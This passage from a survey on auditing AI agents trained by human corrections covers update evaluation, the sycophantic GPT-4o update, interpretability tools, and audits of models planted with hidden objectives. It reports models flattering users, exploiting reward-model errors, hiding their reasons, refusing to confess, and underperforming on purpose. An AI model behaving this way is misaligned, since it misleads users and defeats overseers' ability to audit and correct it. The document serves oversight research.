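Brown and colleagues also tried three shortcuts for testing robots when only their actions can be observed. All three can pass a misaligned robot, but they never fail an aligned one. The first asks about states where the person's reward makes a good choice especially valuable, much as HIGHLIGHTS does with the agent's. It needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward was no more complex. The second asks about states along especially instructive routes. It needed fewer questions and was almost always right. The third asks only about the states behind the non-redundant conditions. It needed even fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots.

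In a driving simulator with simulated human preferences, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of these tests had only six questions. When the researchers used their own preferences, the highest accuracy was 72%. This figure is uncertain because they had judged whether each robot was aligned by looking at only one of its trajectories.

They also prove that two specially built environments are enough to test a robot for every environment with the same states and reward. In each state, the robot can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. Suppose a person values a state at 0.6, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, and allows an error of 0.05. The gamble reaches the best state 55% of the time in the first environment, so the robot should stay, and 65% of the time in the second, so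 it should gamble. If the robot chooses correctly in every state of both environments, its value for each state is within 0.05 of the person's. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limits its loss in any environment to 10 points out of a possible 100.

However, the two tests require the robot's complete policy in both environments, so they may involve thousands of actions. The robot also has to understand the new rules and plan for them. As with the swapped corridors, a frozen policy's choices would reveal nothing about the robot's values.

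### Can people tell whether an update helped?

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied people who had corrected an agent themselves. The agent moved around a grid, collecting colored balls on the way to a goal. A blue ball was worth 4 points, a green one 2 and a red one −2. The agent lost 3 points for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants learned these values, took a quiz and played three practice games. The study recruited 308 people and kept 280, excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check.

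Each participant completed five rounds. In each round, she watched the agent play one board, reviewed its moves, and entered the action she would have preferred wherever she disagreed. The software then picked a new policy from six that the researchers had trained in advance. It picked the policy that agreed most with all her corrections so far, considering only those near the current policy. She saw a display of the change and decided whether to keep the update. The researchers told everyone that updates could make the agent worse.

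The display depended on the group. For 62 people, the software replayed the board they had just corrected, with the old and new policies side by side. For 76, it showed both policies on a random board. For 73, it chose the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The remaining 69 got only a text notice, and the agent adopted every update automatically.

Solomon and colleagues judged each choice by which policy scored higher on the corrected board and, separately, by which had the higher average score over 18 boards.

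| | Replay of the corrected board | Contrasting board |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice on harmful updates, judged over 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Right choice on helpful updates, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Average rating for "helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" | 5.06 | 4.55 |
| Average rating of the final agent's skill, where 4 means "same as mine" | 3.13 | 3.64 |

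People who saw the replay kept more than half of the updates that made the agent worse overall, so they did worse than chance at rejecting them. This is probably partly because the software picks the policy that best matches the person's corrections, so an update is most likely to look good on the corrected board. In the group with automatic updates, 74% of the updates raised the score on the corrected board, but only 65% raised it across all the boards.

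Nevertheless, people found the replay clearer about what their feedback had done, and it did show them this for one board. Overall satisfaction with the displays was about the same in all three groups that saw one. An operator could mistake evidence that the agent learned a correction for evidence that the agent is now better.

The contrasting boards also led to better agents. The final policy had an average score of 9.77 in that group, compared with 9.02 for random boards and 8.11 for automatic updates. At the end, participants chose whether to play the last game themselves or let the agent play, with a bonus that depended on the score. In the contrast group, but not in the others, people who trusted the agent had better agents than those who didn't. More people in this group let the agent play, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the random-board group.

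The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of some of these results. The published statistics for the choices are too large to be based on one value per person, so the tests seem to treat each person's choices in successive rounds as independent. Still, a gap of 31 percentage points on harmful updates is large.

An auditor faces two more serious limits. Solomon and colleagues used the true score to pick the contrasting boards, which the auditor of a real agent doesn't have. Even with the true score, one board can give the wrong impression. An update that gains 1 point on 17 boards and loses 5 on the last one improves the average score, but the contrasting board shows only the loss. An auditor looking for accidents might prefer that, but someone deciding whether to keep the update needs to know how typical the board is.

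The other limit is that the corrections selected a policy from a bank of fully trained ones instead of training one. Each policy in the bank pursued its own consistent set of preferences, such as a strong or weak aversion to lava, so the differences between two policies are likely to be large and easy to describe. A real update from a few corrections may change hundreds of actions slightly, or produce one strange action in a rare situation. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their grid lacks the richness of real settings, and that experts might judge differently from their participants.

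### Choosing situations without the true score

Policy disagreement only partly removes the first of these limits. An auditor can find where two versions act differently without knowing which action is better, but she still needs a measure of importance to decide which situations to show. DISAGREEMENTS uses the agents' own Q-values for this, and they can be wrong in the same way as the behavior she is checking. A policy trained by imitation, such as HG-DAgger's, may not have Q-values.

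The ranking can also miss harm, because it compares only the last states of the two clips. Suppose the old robot passes within centimeters of a worker, the new one takes the detour, and both reach the packing station before their clips end. The last states are the same, so the disagreement has an importance of zero. The auditor could instead rank clips by how close the robot came to a person, but then she has decided for herself that distance from people matters. She may well know enough to decide that, since it takes much less knowledge than writing a complete score, but ranking by distance won't help with harms she hasn't thought of.

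To catch some of the changes that the ranking misses, the auditor can show people a random sample of disagreements between the two versions alongside the highest-ranked ones. The sample would also show them roughly how common each kind of change is. She should add situations where the versions agree, such as a worker under an unlit bulb, to check whether the update failed to teach the intended lesson.

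It's unclear whether people would then do as well as they did with the contrasting boards. Solomon and colleagues didn't test boards chosen by disagreement, and Amitai and Amir tested separately trained agents rather than successive versions of one agent. The people in the gridworld study also knew what every ball was worth, and a clip of two robots taking different routes is less useful to someone who isn't sure which route is right.

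### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The feedback behind this update came from users' ratings rather than operators' corrections. A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked a reply but not what the model should have written, and the users who rate replies aren't responsible for supervising the model.

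OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of several reward signals. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies.

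A moderate increase in the weight given to users' ratings can reverse what training encourages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest reply scores 0.82 and the flattering one 0.69. If they count for 50%, the honest reply scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75.

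Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured it. OpenAI gave the positive evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions.

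The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed, because one of their measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for getting better ratings. A rise in the ratings would show that training had worked, but not that the replies were better for users. The gridworld replay had a similar weakness, since it tested each update on the same board used to select it.

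The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

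Comparing the two versions could have given the testers something more specific to report than a feeling. An auditor could give both versions the same business plan with an obvious flaw many times and compare the replies. If the old version points out the flaw in 80% of its replies and the new one in 40%, that prompt belongs near the top of her list. She can find it without a true score, but only if her prompts include plans with obvious flaws. She also has to choose carefully who judges the replies, because people who enjoy the praise may well prefer the new version.

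## Looking for the learned preference inside the network

An auditor who has the weights can run the policy on any scene and record its *activations*, the numbers each layer of the network computes to produce an action. These activations can support three different claims about the yellow light, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the network represents the light, meaning that its activations differ when the light is on. This is true of almost any network with a camera, even if the light doesn't affect its choices. A stronger claim is that these activations affect the robot's choice, so that changing only them would send it down the other aisle. The strongest is that the robot has the goal of avoiding lights. It would then find new ways to avoid them, such as pressing a switch it had never used. A robot that had only a habit of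 turning away from the short aisle under a yellow light would not press the switch.

### Predicting feedback from activations

A *probe* is a small model that predicts something from a network's activations. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used probes to study what language models had learned from feedback. In one task, they trained three small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive).

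The researchers trained a linear probe on activations from the five layers whose weights had changed most during the network's training, after passing those activations through sparse autoencoders (SAEs). To make the training labels, they used sentences that differ in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured how far the activations for "great" and "awful" were from those for "okay", and made the distance for "awful" negative. The probe learned to predict this signed distance from a word's activations, and the researchers compared its predictions with people's ratings.

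The probes got the sign right for 76% to 92% of the words but hardly recovered the ratings themselves. The rank correlation was 0.09 for the best model and indistinguishable from zero for the other two. One probe predicted a rating of −0.81 for "precious", which people had rated 2.7. In two other tasks, where the probe only had to tell rewarded text from penalized text, it was right at least 99.8% of the time.

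That last figure is of limited use to an auditor because Marks and colleagues use an untrained probe as the baseline, not a probe trained on the original model. A language model can probably tell toxic text from harmless text before anyone gives it feedback. An auditor should train the same probe on the reference policy. If the probe detects the yellow light equally well in both models, the corrections didn't create the representation, though they may have changed how the network uses it.

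The researchers also set to zero the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and didn't change in the third. These features therefore had at most a modest effect on what the models wrote.

### Comparing activations before and after an update

*Model diffing* looks for differences between the internals of two versions of a network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that a simple version works surprisingly well in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran the old and new versions of a language model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, subtracted the old activations from the new ones in a middle layer, and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens. To interpret an averaged difference, they inserted it into a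 prompt that makes the model name the word closest to it. They also *steered* the model by adding the difference to its activations while it wrote. When asked for a joke, a steered model that had been trained on risky financial advice recommended tripling one's risk.

The Activation Difference Lens was tested on 33 models, each trained on narrow material such as false facts about baking or hints about a secret word. A GPT-5 agent that saw the lens's results and could send five prompts to the model from before and after this training identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but without the lens's results identified it for 39%.

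The trace also affects the model's predictions. Minder and colleagues took the part of the new model's activations that lies along the difference between the two versions and replaced it with the old version's values. The model then became worse at predicting its training texts. Two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by giving cake-related words a higher probability in every context.

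The trace fades when the training data become more varied. Adding one unrelated text for every ten narrow ones weakened it significantly. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

Averaging can also hide a learned preference that applies only in some situations. Suppose an update raises an activation by 2 when the light is on and leaves it unchanged otherwise. If the light is on in 5% of the scenes, the average change is only 0.1. Averaging lit and dark scenes separately would show changes of 2 and 0, but an auditor has to suspect that the light matters before she knows to split the scenes that way.

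*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing outputs. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Diff Mining finds the tokens whose logits rose most and counts how often they recur across many texts. Within one context, a change in logits equals the log-ratio plus a constant, so the method in effect reads the implicit reward on text unrelated to the training. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two unrelated texts for each narrow one. In models with planted biases, it found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

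The method can also group tokens that rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group was about baking and another about programming. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. An auditor could similarly group the warehouse scenes by how the robot's action probabilities changed. The lit aisles might then form one group, even if the auditor had not thought to check lighting.

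Some differences between two versions come from chance. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, repeated the same training with different random seeds and measured how far the results were from one another. Their measure compares the 10,000 strongest links between features that are active together in two layers, and is 0 when both versions have the same links:

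| Training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model | Distance from the original model | Distance between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 29 steps | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| Light reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Only imitation changed the model's links by clearly more than the difference between two reruns. Reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy at its task, but the change in its links was no larger than that difference, so an auditor who finds nothing unusual can't conclude that the agent learned nothing. Chen and colleagues also prove that, if the original model is treated as one more rerun, four reruns can't give a p-value below 0.2, however large the effect looks. Their causal test gave inconsistent results, so they don't claim that even the clear shift from imitation is a changed mechanism.

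### SAEs and interventions on the agent's own activations

In IR³, the auditor applies SAEs to a reward network she trained herself. She can also apply one to the agent's own activations, which removes the doubt about whether the agent has the same features. She still has to name the features, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a name that fits may stop fitting when the data change. In the warehouse's records, a feature for lights and a feature for workers are active in the same scenes, so she has to show the network a worker under an unlit bulb before she can name either.

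To compare two versions, she can use a *crosscoder*, an SAE that learns one set of features for both networks and shows which are specific to one of them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a variant for narrow training. When given two identical copies of a model, this variant found no features that stood out, a check that every such method should pass.

None of this shows that a feature affects the action. To test that, the auditor has to change only the feature. She can set it to zero (ablation), copy in its value from another scene (patching) or increase it (steering). Suppose that in offline runs with the worker present, the robot takes the short aisle with probability 0.2 when the light is on and 0.7 when it is off. She then reruns the lit scene with the light feature's value patched in from the dark one. If the probability rises to 0.7, the feature accounts for the whole effect of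 the light. If it stays at 0.2, either the network doesn't use this feature to choose an aisle, or it has a second copy elsewhere.

She should also patch a few unrelated features by a similar amount, since any large disturbance may change the robot's choice. She should be especially careful with steering, because a large change can produce activations that never occur in normal operation. For example, a robot that swerves when she multiplies the light feature by 20 may not respond to that feature at its usual strength.

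Patching can't show that the robot has a goal, because a robot with only a fixed habit would pass the same test. To tell the two apart, she needs new situations where the habit and the goal lead to different actions, like the one with the switch.

### The hidden-objectives audit

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known attempt to find a goal inside a model. One group of researchers planted a goal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four other teams tried to find it without knowing what it was.

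The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had never been trained to exploit. These behaviors had nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models gave high scores to them, which is good evidence that the model was pursuing high scores and hadn't just learned a list of habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit its reasons.

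Three teams received the model and a representative part of its training data, while the fourth received no data. After an open investigation, the researchers revealed one of the odd behaviors and asked each team to explain it and to list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with data gave the correct explanation and identified the 52 errors, but the fourth did not find the cause.

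The teams chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), and forced it to continue a fake private note about what not to mention. Some also used sparse autoencoders. The decisive step was finding the few training documents that described the errors. The fastest team found them after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the autoencoder features that the sentence activated until one led to the documents.

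That success seemed to show that SAEs can extract information a model has learned but won't output. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar to the same sentence worked just as well. SAEs did better when starting from an omelette recipe that included chocolate. A search for similar texts returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote this one included some for reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

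The study therefore has evidence for all three claims. The features show that the model represented the errors, and switching the features shows that they affected its writing. The evidence for a goal came from behaviors the model was not trained to show, and only the people who planted the goal knew which those were. To identify such behaviors in an agent that learned from operators, the auditor would need the correction log.

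### Descriptions in words

Several methods produce a description in English instead of a list of features. An *activation oracle* (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as whether the model is hiding something. In a *natural language autoencoder*, which needs no questions, one network describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both networks when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

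In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave a natural language autoencoder the difference between a model's activations before and after training. For most of the models trained to conceal a secret word, the autoencoder's descriptions included the word before the model had written anything. However, the descriptions mentioned "book" for almost every model, so the autoencoder's success with the model hiding "book" means little. Agents also tried to identify the training of three models that had been taught to give harmful advice. They averaged 3.55 out of 5 with the Activation Difference Lens, 3.18 with activation oracles, 2.67 with the autoencoder, and 1.80 when they could only ask questions.

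The autoencoder still worked after light retraining of the model it was built for, but not after heavy retraining on code. Someone auditing an agent that keeps learning would have to check regularly that their autoencoder still reconstructs the agent's activations accurately.

A fluent description can also be wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the rebuilding test doesn't penalize false additions, and traces this gap to the training objective. If a description says "yellow light, worker nearby, slowing down for safety", the second network may ignore the last phrase, and nothing discourages the first from adding it. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may work out the original text from the activations and answer from the text alone. An oracle that recognizes a worker in the scene could then report a plausible guess that the robot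 is avoiding him. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a retrained oracle can't report a concept present in the activations. More training isn't a reliable fix. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that it improved results on every test at first but could later worsen results on some auditing tests.

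Another approach is to train a model to describe its own changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on models with known changes. When the adapter is added to another retrained version of the same base model, that version describes what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended this by training an adapter on hundreds of models with behaviors from eight categories. They tested it on a copy of the model with the 52 reward-model errors, rebuilt on Llama 3.3. With the adapter, the model's answers described 16 of the behaviors, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned trying to get high scores.

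Such an adapter takes a lot of work to build but little to apply, which would suit an agent that gets new weights every week. Its main weakness is false alarms. On two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of its answers described behavior of this kind, but so did 15.8% of its answers on models that don't.

### How often auditors succeed

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess it. An auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the model using one extra tool and then makes ten guesses at the hidden behavior. It succeeds if any guess is right.

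| Extra tool | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | no | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with a helper model | no | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the reply, with a helper model | no | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | yes | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations did worse than the best tools that don't. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall, although in one case they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Steering toward honesty did harm because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued as leads.

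Shenoy and colleagues report 59% with their adapter, 53% with the next-best tool they compared, and 44% with the best one that uses activations. The adapter's lead may be very small, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% with their own best tool.

Good evidence doesn't always help the agent. In models that cheat on programming tests, the SAE found features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human auditor might do better, though people also struggle. Kocher and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which a team had to pick out two deliberately underperforming models from a set of five and classified only one of the five correctly.

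The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behavior. On the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool added more than 2.1 points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related pattern for planted medical biases. An auditor who could only question a model succeeded more often when the model talked more readily about its bias, with a correlation of 0.79.

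### Would the tools find a lesson from corrections?

Corrections resemble the hardest group more than the easiest, because operators demonstrate what they want and rarely write documents about it. They also supply far less data. Each AuditBench model learned its behavior from 3,000 demonstrations or 40,000 documents, while PHIL trained on five correction episodes per condition and OpenClaw-RL updates after 16 samples. A few weeks of corrections from several people would mix many small lessons, some of them contradictory, and the Activation Difference Lens stops detecting the trace under those conditions. An agent's tendency to defer to one operator may leave no trace distinguishable from a rerun.

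None of these studies tested a robot or a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Several of the methods depend on the model's ability to turn activations into words, which a policy that outputs only motions doesn't have. A vision-language-action policy built on a language model might keep some of that ability, but the autoencoder's failure after heavy retraining gives reason to doubt it. Probes, activation differences and patching don't need words, so they should be easier to adapt.

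The auditor may get a stronger signal by comparing versions that are further apart. If ten weekly updates each shift an activation by 1 in the same direction, with independent random noise of 2, the total shift is 10, while the noise grows to only about 6.3. Shifts in opposite directions would cancel, though, so she should also compare the versions in between.

An auditor can test how sensitive her tools are by planting a lesson herself. She takes ten copies of the robot, trains each on the usual data plus a few corrections that teach it to avoid green floor markings, and runs the audit. Suppose the audit detects the planted lesson in only two copies. If she thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that the real robot had learned a similar false lesson, an audit that finds nothing should lower her estimate only to about 44%, even if the audit never gives false alarms.

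## Tracing a behaviour to the corrections that taught it

Tools for looking inside a network may not detect a lesson learned from a few corrections. If the developers kept a record of the training, an auditor can start from the corrections instead. In the warehouse, she could look up every occasion when someone diverted the robot and check whether the light was on. She could also repeat the training without one operator's corrections and see whether the robot still avoids the light.

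### What the log has to contain

Each entry in Pathak and Krishna's log has its own use in an audit:

| Entry | What the auditor needs it for |
|---|---|
| Who corrected the agent, and when | To select one person's corrections |
| The situation and the correction | To see what else was present, such as the light, and to train on the correction again |
| The agent's own action at that moment | To see how far the operator moved it |
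| The order of the updates | To repeat them in sequence, since another order gives a different policy |
| The random seed and number of steps for each update | To repeat each update exactly |
| A checkpoint from before each update (optional) | To start partway through and save computation |

To repeat the training, she also needs the original policy, the original demonstrations and the rule for mixing old and new data. For language models, *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a more detailed record, with the exact order of the training examples and a random seed and learning rate for each small batch. Reproducing the training exactly from this record also requires the same software, type of device and number format.

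A log of corrections leaves out the runs that nobody corrected. An auditor who wants to know whether the robot ever encountered a lit light over an empty aisle would need a record of those runs too.

The order of the updates matters for large models as well as small ones. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then used the same procedure to make each model forget one of the datasets. The effect on the models' accuracy at mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders, and the models generally forgot a dataset most slowly when they had learned it last. Two agents that learned the same corrections in different orders can therefore respond very differently to the same attempt to remove one person's corrections.

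### Replaying a deployment without one person

To judge whether a removal worked, we need to know how the robot would have behaved if the person had never corrected it. Pathak and Krishna call this the *counterfactual policy*. Nobody could compute it for a real warehouse, because the other operators would have to repeat weeks of work with a different robot. Pathak and Krishna replaced the operators with programs that had fixed preferences, so they could rerun the whole deployment with one program left out.

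The experiments use two simulated tasks. In one, a robot carries an object through a high or a low gap in a wall and sets it down. In the other, an arm with three joints lifts an object over a block and onto a shelf. The scripted users disagree about which gap to use, which way the elbow should point, where the object should go and how fast the robot may move. Three users take turns over twelve sessions. In each session, one user watches ten attempts and intervenes when the robot does something they dislike. The software then trains the policy for 200 steps. Half of each training batch comes from the new corrections, a quarter from earlier ones and a quarter from the original demonstrations.

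Pathak and Krishna compared two main ways to remove a user. Replay starts from the checkpoint saved before that user's first session and repeats the other users' later sessions in their original order, with the same seeds. One-pass retraining starts from the original policy and trains on the other users' corrections together, in random order. They then measured how much each resulting policy's behaviour differed from the counterfactual policy's. Two runs of the same deployment with different seeds also produce slightly different policies, so they used that difference, the *noise floor*, as their unit.

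With takeovers, replay ended 0.91 noise floors from the counterfactual policy in the delivery task and 0.90 in the arm task, which is as close as training noise allows. One-pass retraining ended 1.30 noise floors away in the delivery task, but in the arm task it also came close to its noise floor on average, so the evidence against it comes mainly from the delivery task.

Retraining failed even when no correction could depend on anyone else's. Pathak and Krishna had every user correct the original robot, instead of one that the removed user had already changed, and retraining still ended 1.30 noise floors away. It fails because it loses the order of training, in which the latest sessions come last. Retraining also shifted the robot toward the preferences of whichever user came first in each round of sessions, and when the researchers reversed the order, it favored a different user. A developer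 who deletes one operator's data and retrains could therefore unintentionally strengthen another operator's preferences.

In that same test, replay reproduced the counterfactual policy exactly, because the remaining corrections were identical. In the normal deployment, the replayed policy differed from the counterfactual one by almost one noise floor. So the removed user does affect how the others take over, but this changes the final policy about as much as a new random seed does.

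Methods that took less compute made the robot less successful. Training the deployed arm to fit one user's corrections less closely lowered its success rate from 76% to 54%. Pathak and Krishna also tried giving each user a separate add-on network that could be deleted, but deleting one lowered the success rate to 2% because the add-ons had learned to work together.

### Why partial corrections are harder to remove

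When operators only nudge the robot, their corrections include part of what other people taught it. Suppose the morning operator has taught the robot to steer 20 degrees left at a junction, and the evening operator, who wants 20 degrees right, nudges it with a strength of 0.3. As in the earlier example of a partial correction, the log records 8 degrees left, or −8 if right counts as positive. Without the morning operator, the robot might have steered 10 degrees right on its own. The evening operator's nudge would then have given

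$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 20 = 13,$$

or 13 degrees right. Deleting the morning operator's corrections leaves the −8 in the log, because it belongs to the evening operator, and a replay trains on it again. With a takeover, the log would show 20 degrees right in both cases.

At a strength of 0.3, replay ended 1.50 noise floors from the counterfactual policy in the delivery task and 1.69 in the arm task. Pathak and Krishna also tested other strengths in the delivery task. Between 0.2 and 0.6, no method they tried recovered the counterfactual policy, and one-pass retraining removed no more of the person's influence than doing nothing. Replay worked at 0.8 and above, where little of the robot's own action remains in the record, and at 0.1, perhaps because such weak nudges teach the robot very little.

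Since the log includes the robot's own action, we can tell that the evening operator nudged the robot 12 degrees to the right, from −20 to −8. She would have nudged it less if it had already been turning right. Adding the full 12 degrees to the 10 degrees right that the robot would have chosen without the morning operator therefore gives a correction of 22 degrees right, which is too far.

Pathak and Krishna found that, at every correction strength, rebuilding corrections this way was worse than replaying them unchanged. They attribute this to the overshoot, which grows with strength. But in the example, 22 is closer to the correct 13 than −8 is, so the overshoot can't be the whole explanation at low strengths. They also gave the software each user's true preferred action, which produces the right correction every time. At strengths up to 0.3, this removed 43 to 64% of the error in how often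 the robot followed the removed user's preferences, but it barely changed how far the robot's actions were from the counterfactual policy's. The remaining error comes from where people made their corrections. The removed user had changed which situations the robot got into, and the log has no corrections for situations the robot never reached.

### Finding out who taught a behavior

An auditor may not want to remove anyone, only to find out who is responsible for a behavior. Pathak and Krishna tested this in the delivery task with six users whose preferences they drew at random. They measured each user's true influence by rerunning the deployment without that user and recording how much the robot's choice of gap, drop position or speed changed. They then ranked the users by four estimates that need only the log and compared each ranking with the true one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean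 the same order, and 0 no relation:

| Estimate | Takeovers | Partial corrections at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay without each user | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Replay without each session, added up by user | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Quick estimate from the stored changes in the weights | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Count of corrections in each direction | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Replay took about 18,000 training steps and was no better overall than counting, which took none. But it correctly named the most influential user in 45 to 50% of cases, compared with 17% for both counting and guessing. Its correlation was 0.56 for the choice of gap, higher than for drop position or speed.

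The results were much clearer when one of three users kept teaching the robot to put the object down outside the goal. Replay ranked that user most influential in 85 to 95% of runs. An auditor could reasonably use replay to check a suspicion about someone whose corrections differ sharply from everyone else's, but she shouldn't use it to divide responsibility among six ordinary operators.

Noise may explain some of the weak correlations. In the main experiments, the deployed policy was only 1.0 to 1.75 noise floors from the counterfactual one, so removing all of a person's data changed the robot little more than a new seed would. The true influences are also noisy, because each came from a single rerun. Pathak and Krishna didn't measure how much this matters. Repeating every replay with several seeds and averaging the results might help. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating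 machine unlearning* (2025) recommends averaging over seeds after finding that the apparent success of a removal can depend on the seed of the original training run.

It's also unclear how well these results carry over to real deployments. The policies were small networks with simple inputs, and the scripted users never changed their minds or made mistakes. Real operators do both, and they mix takeovers with nudges.

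Even a perfect replay of the log may not show what would have happened without a particular operator. Suppose the morning operator's takeovers lowered the probability that the robot takes the short aisle from 0.8 to 0.2. The evening operator would have made the same corrections, but by then the robot was already avoiding the aisle. Replaying the log without the morning operator's takeovers gives 0.8, so she seems entirely responsible for the change. Her corrections did teach the behaviour, but if she had never worked there, the evening operator would have taught the robot the same thing and the probability would still be 0.2.

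In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) studies this difference for any system whose later training data depend on what it has already learned. He proves that replays can't, in general, determine the result of a rerun, even if the auditor could replay every possible continuation of the log. He also gives an example with only two rounds of learning where the replay and the rerun give effects of opposite sign, so an auditor relying on the replay would judge a helpful experience to be harmful. The difference becomes small when each update changes the policy only slightly and no action is almost certain or almost impossible.

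Rege shows that an auditor can calculate a rerun's result from logged data if the agent affects later data only through its actions. This condition might hold when operators respond only to what the robot visibly does. The calculation weights each possible history by how much more or less likely the changed policy makes the actions in it. But it averages over many possible histories, and an auditor usually has just one.

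### Old corrections that keep a habit alive

A behaviour can also come from an operator who left long ago. Many systems store earlier corrections in a *replay buffer*, which is unrelated to replaying a log, and keep reusing them in training. If a quarter of each batch comes from the buffer, and that operator made a third of the corrections in it, about 8% of each batch consists of that operator's corrections, and the robot keeps learning their habits. This share shrinks as the buffer fills with other people's corrections, but it never quite reaches zero.

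Pathak and Krishna measured the effect in the delivery task, where the harmful user also preferred a different gap from everyone else. The figures show how much more often the robot used that gap than the counterfactual robot did, in percentage points:

| Rounds of training after the user left | Corrections kept in the buffer | Corrections deleted from the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 66 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 |
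| 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 1 |

The remaining users all corrected this habit, but about 15% of it was still there after eight rounds. Deleting the old corrections from the buffer removed almost all of it within two rounds. The same user's more harmful habit, putting the object down outside the goal, faded completely even with the corrections still in the buffer. The gap preference also faded completely when the remaining users disagreed about which gap to use.

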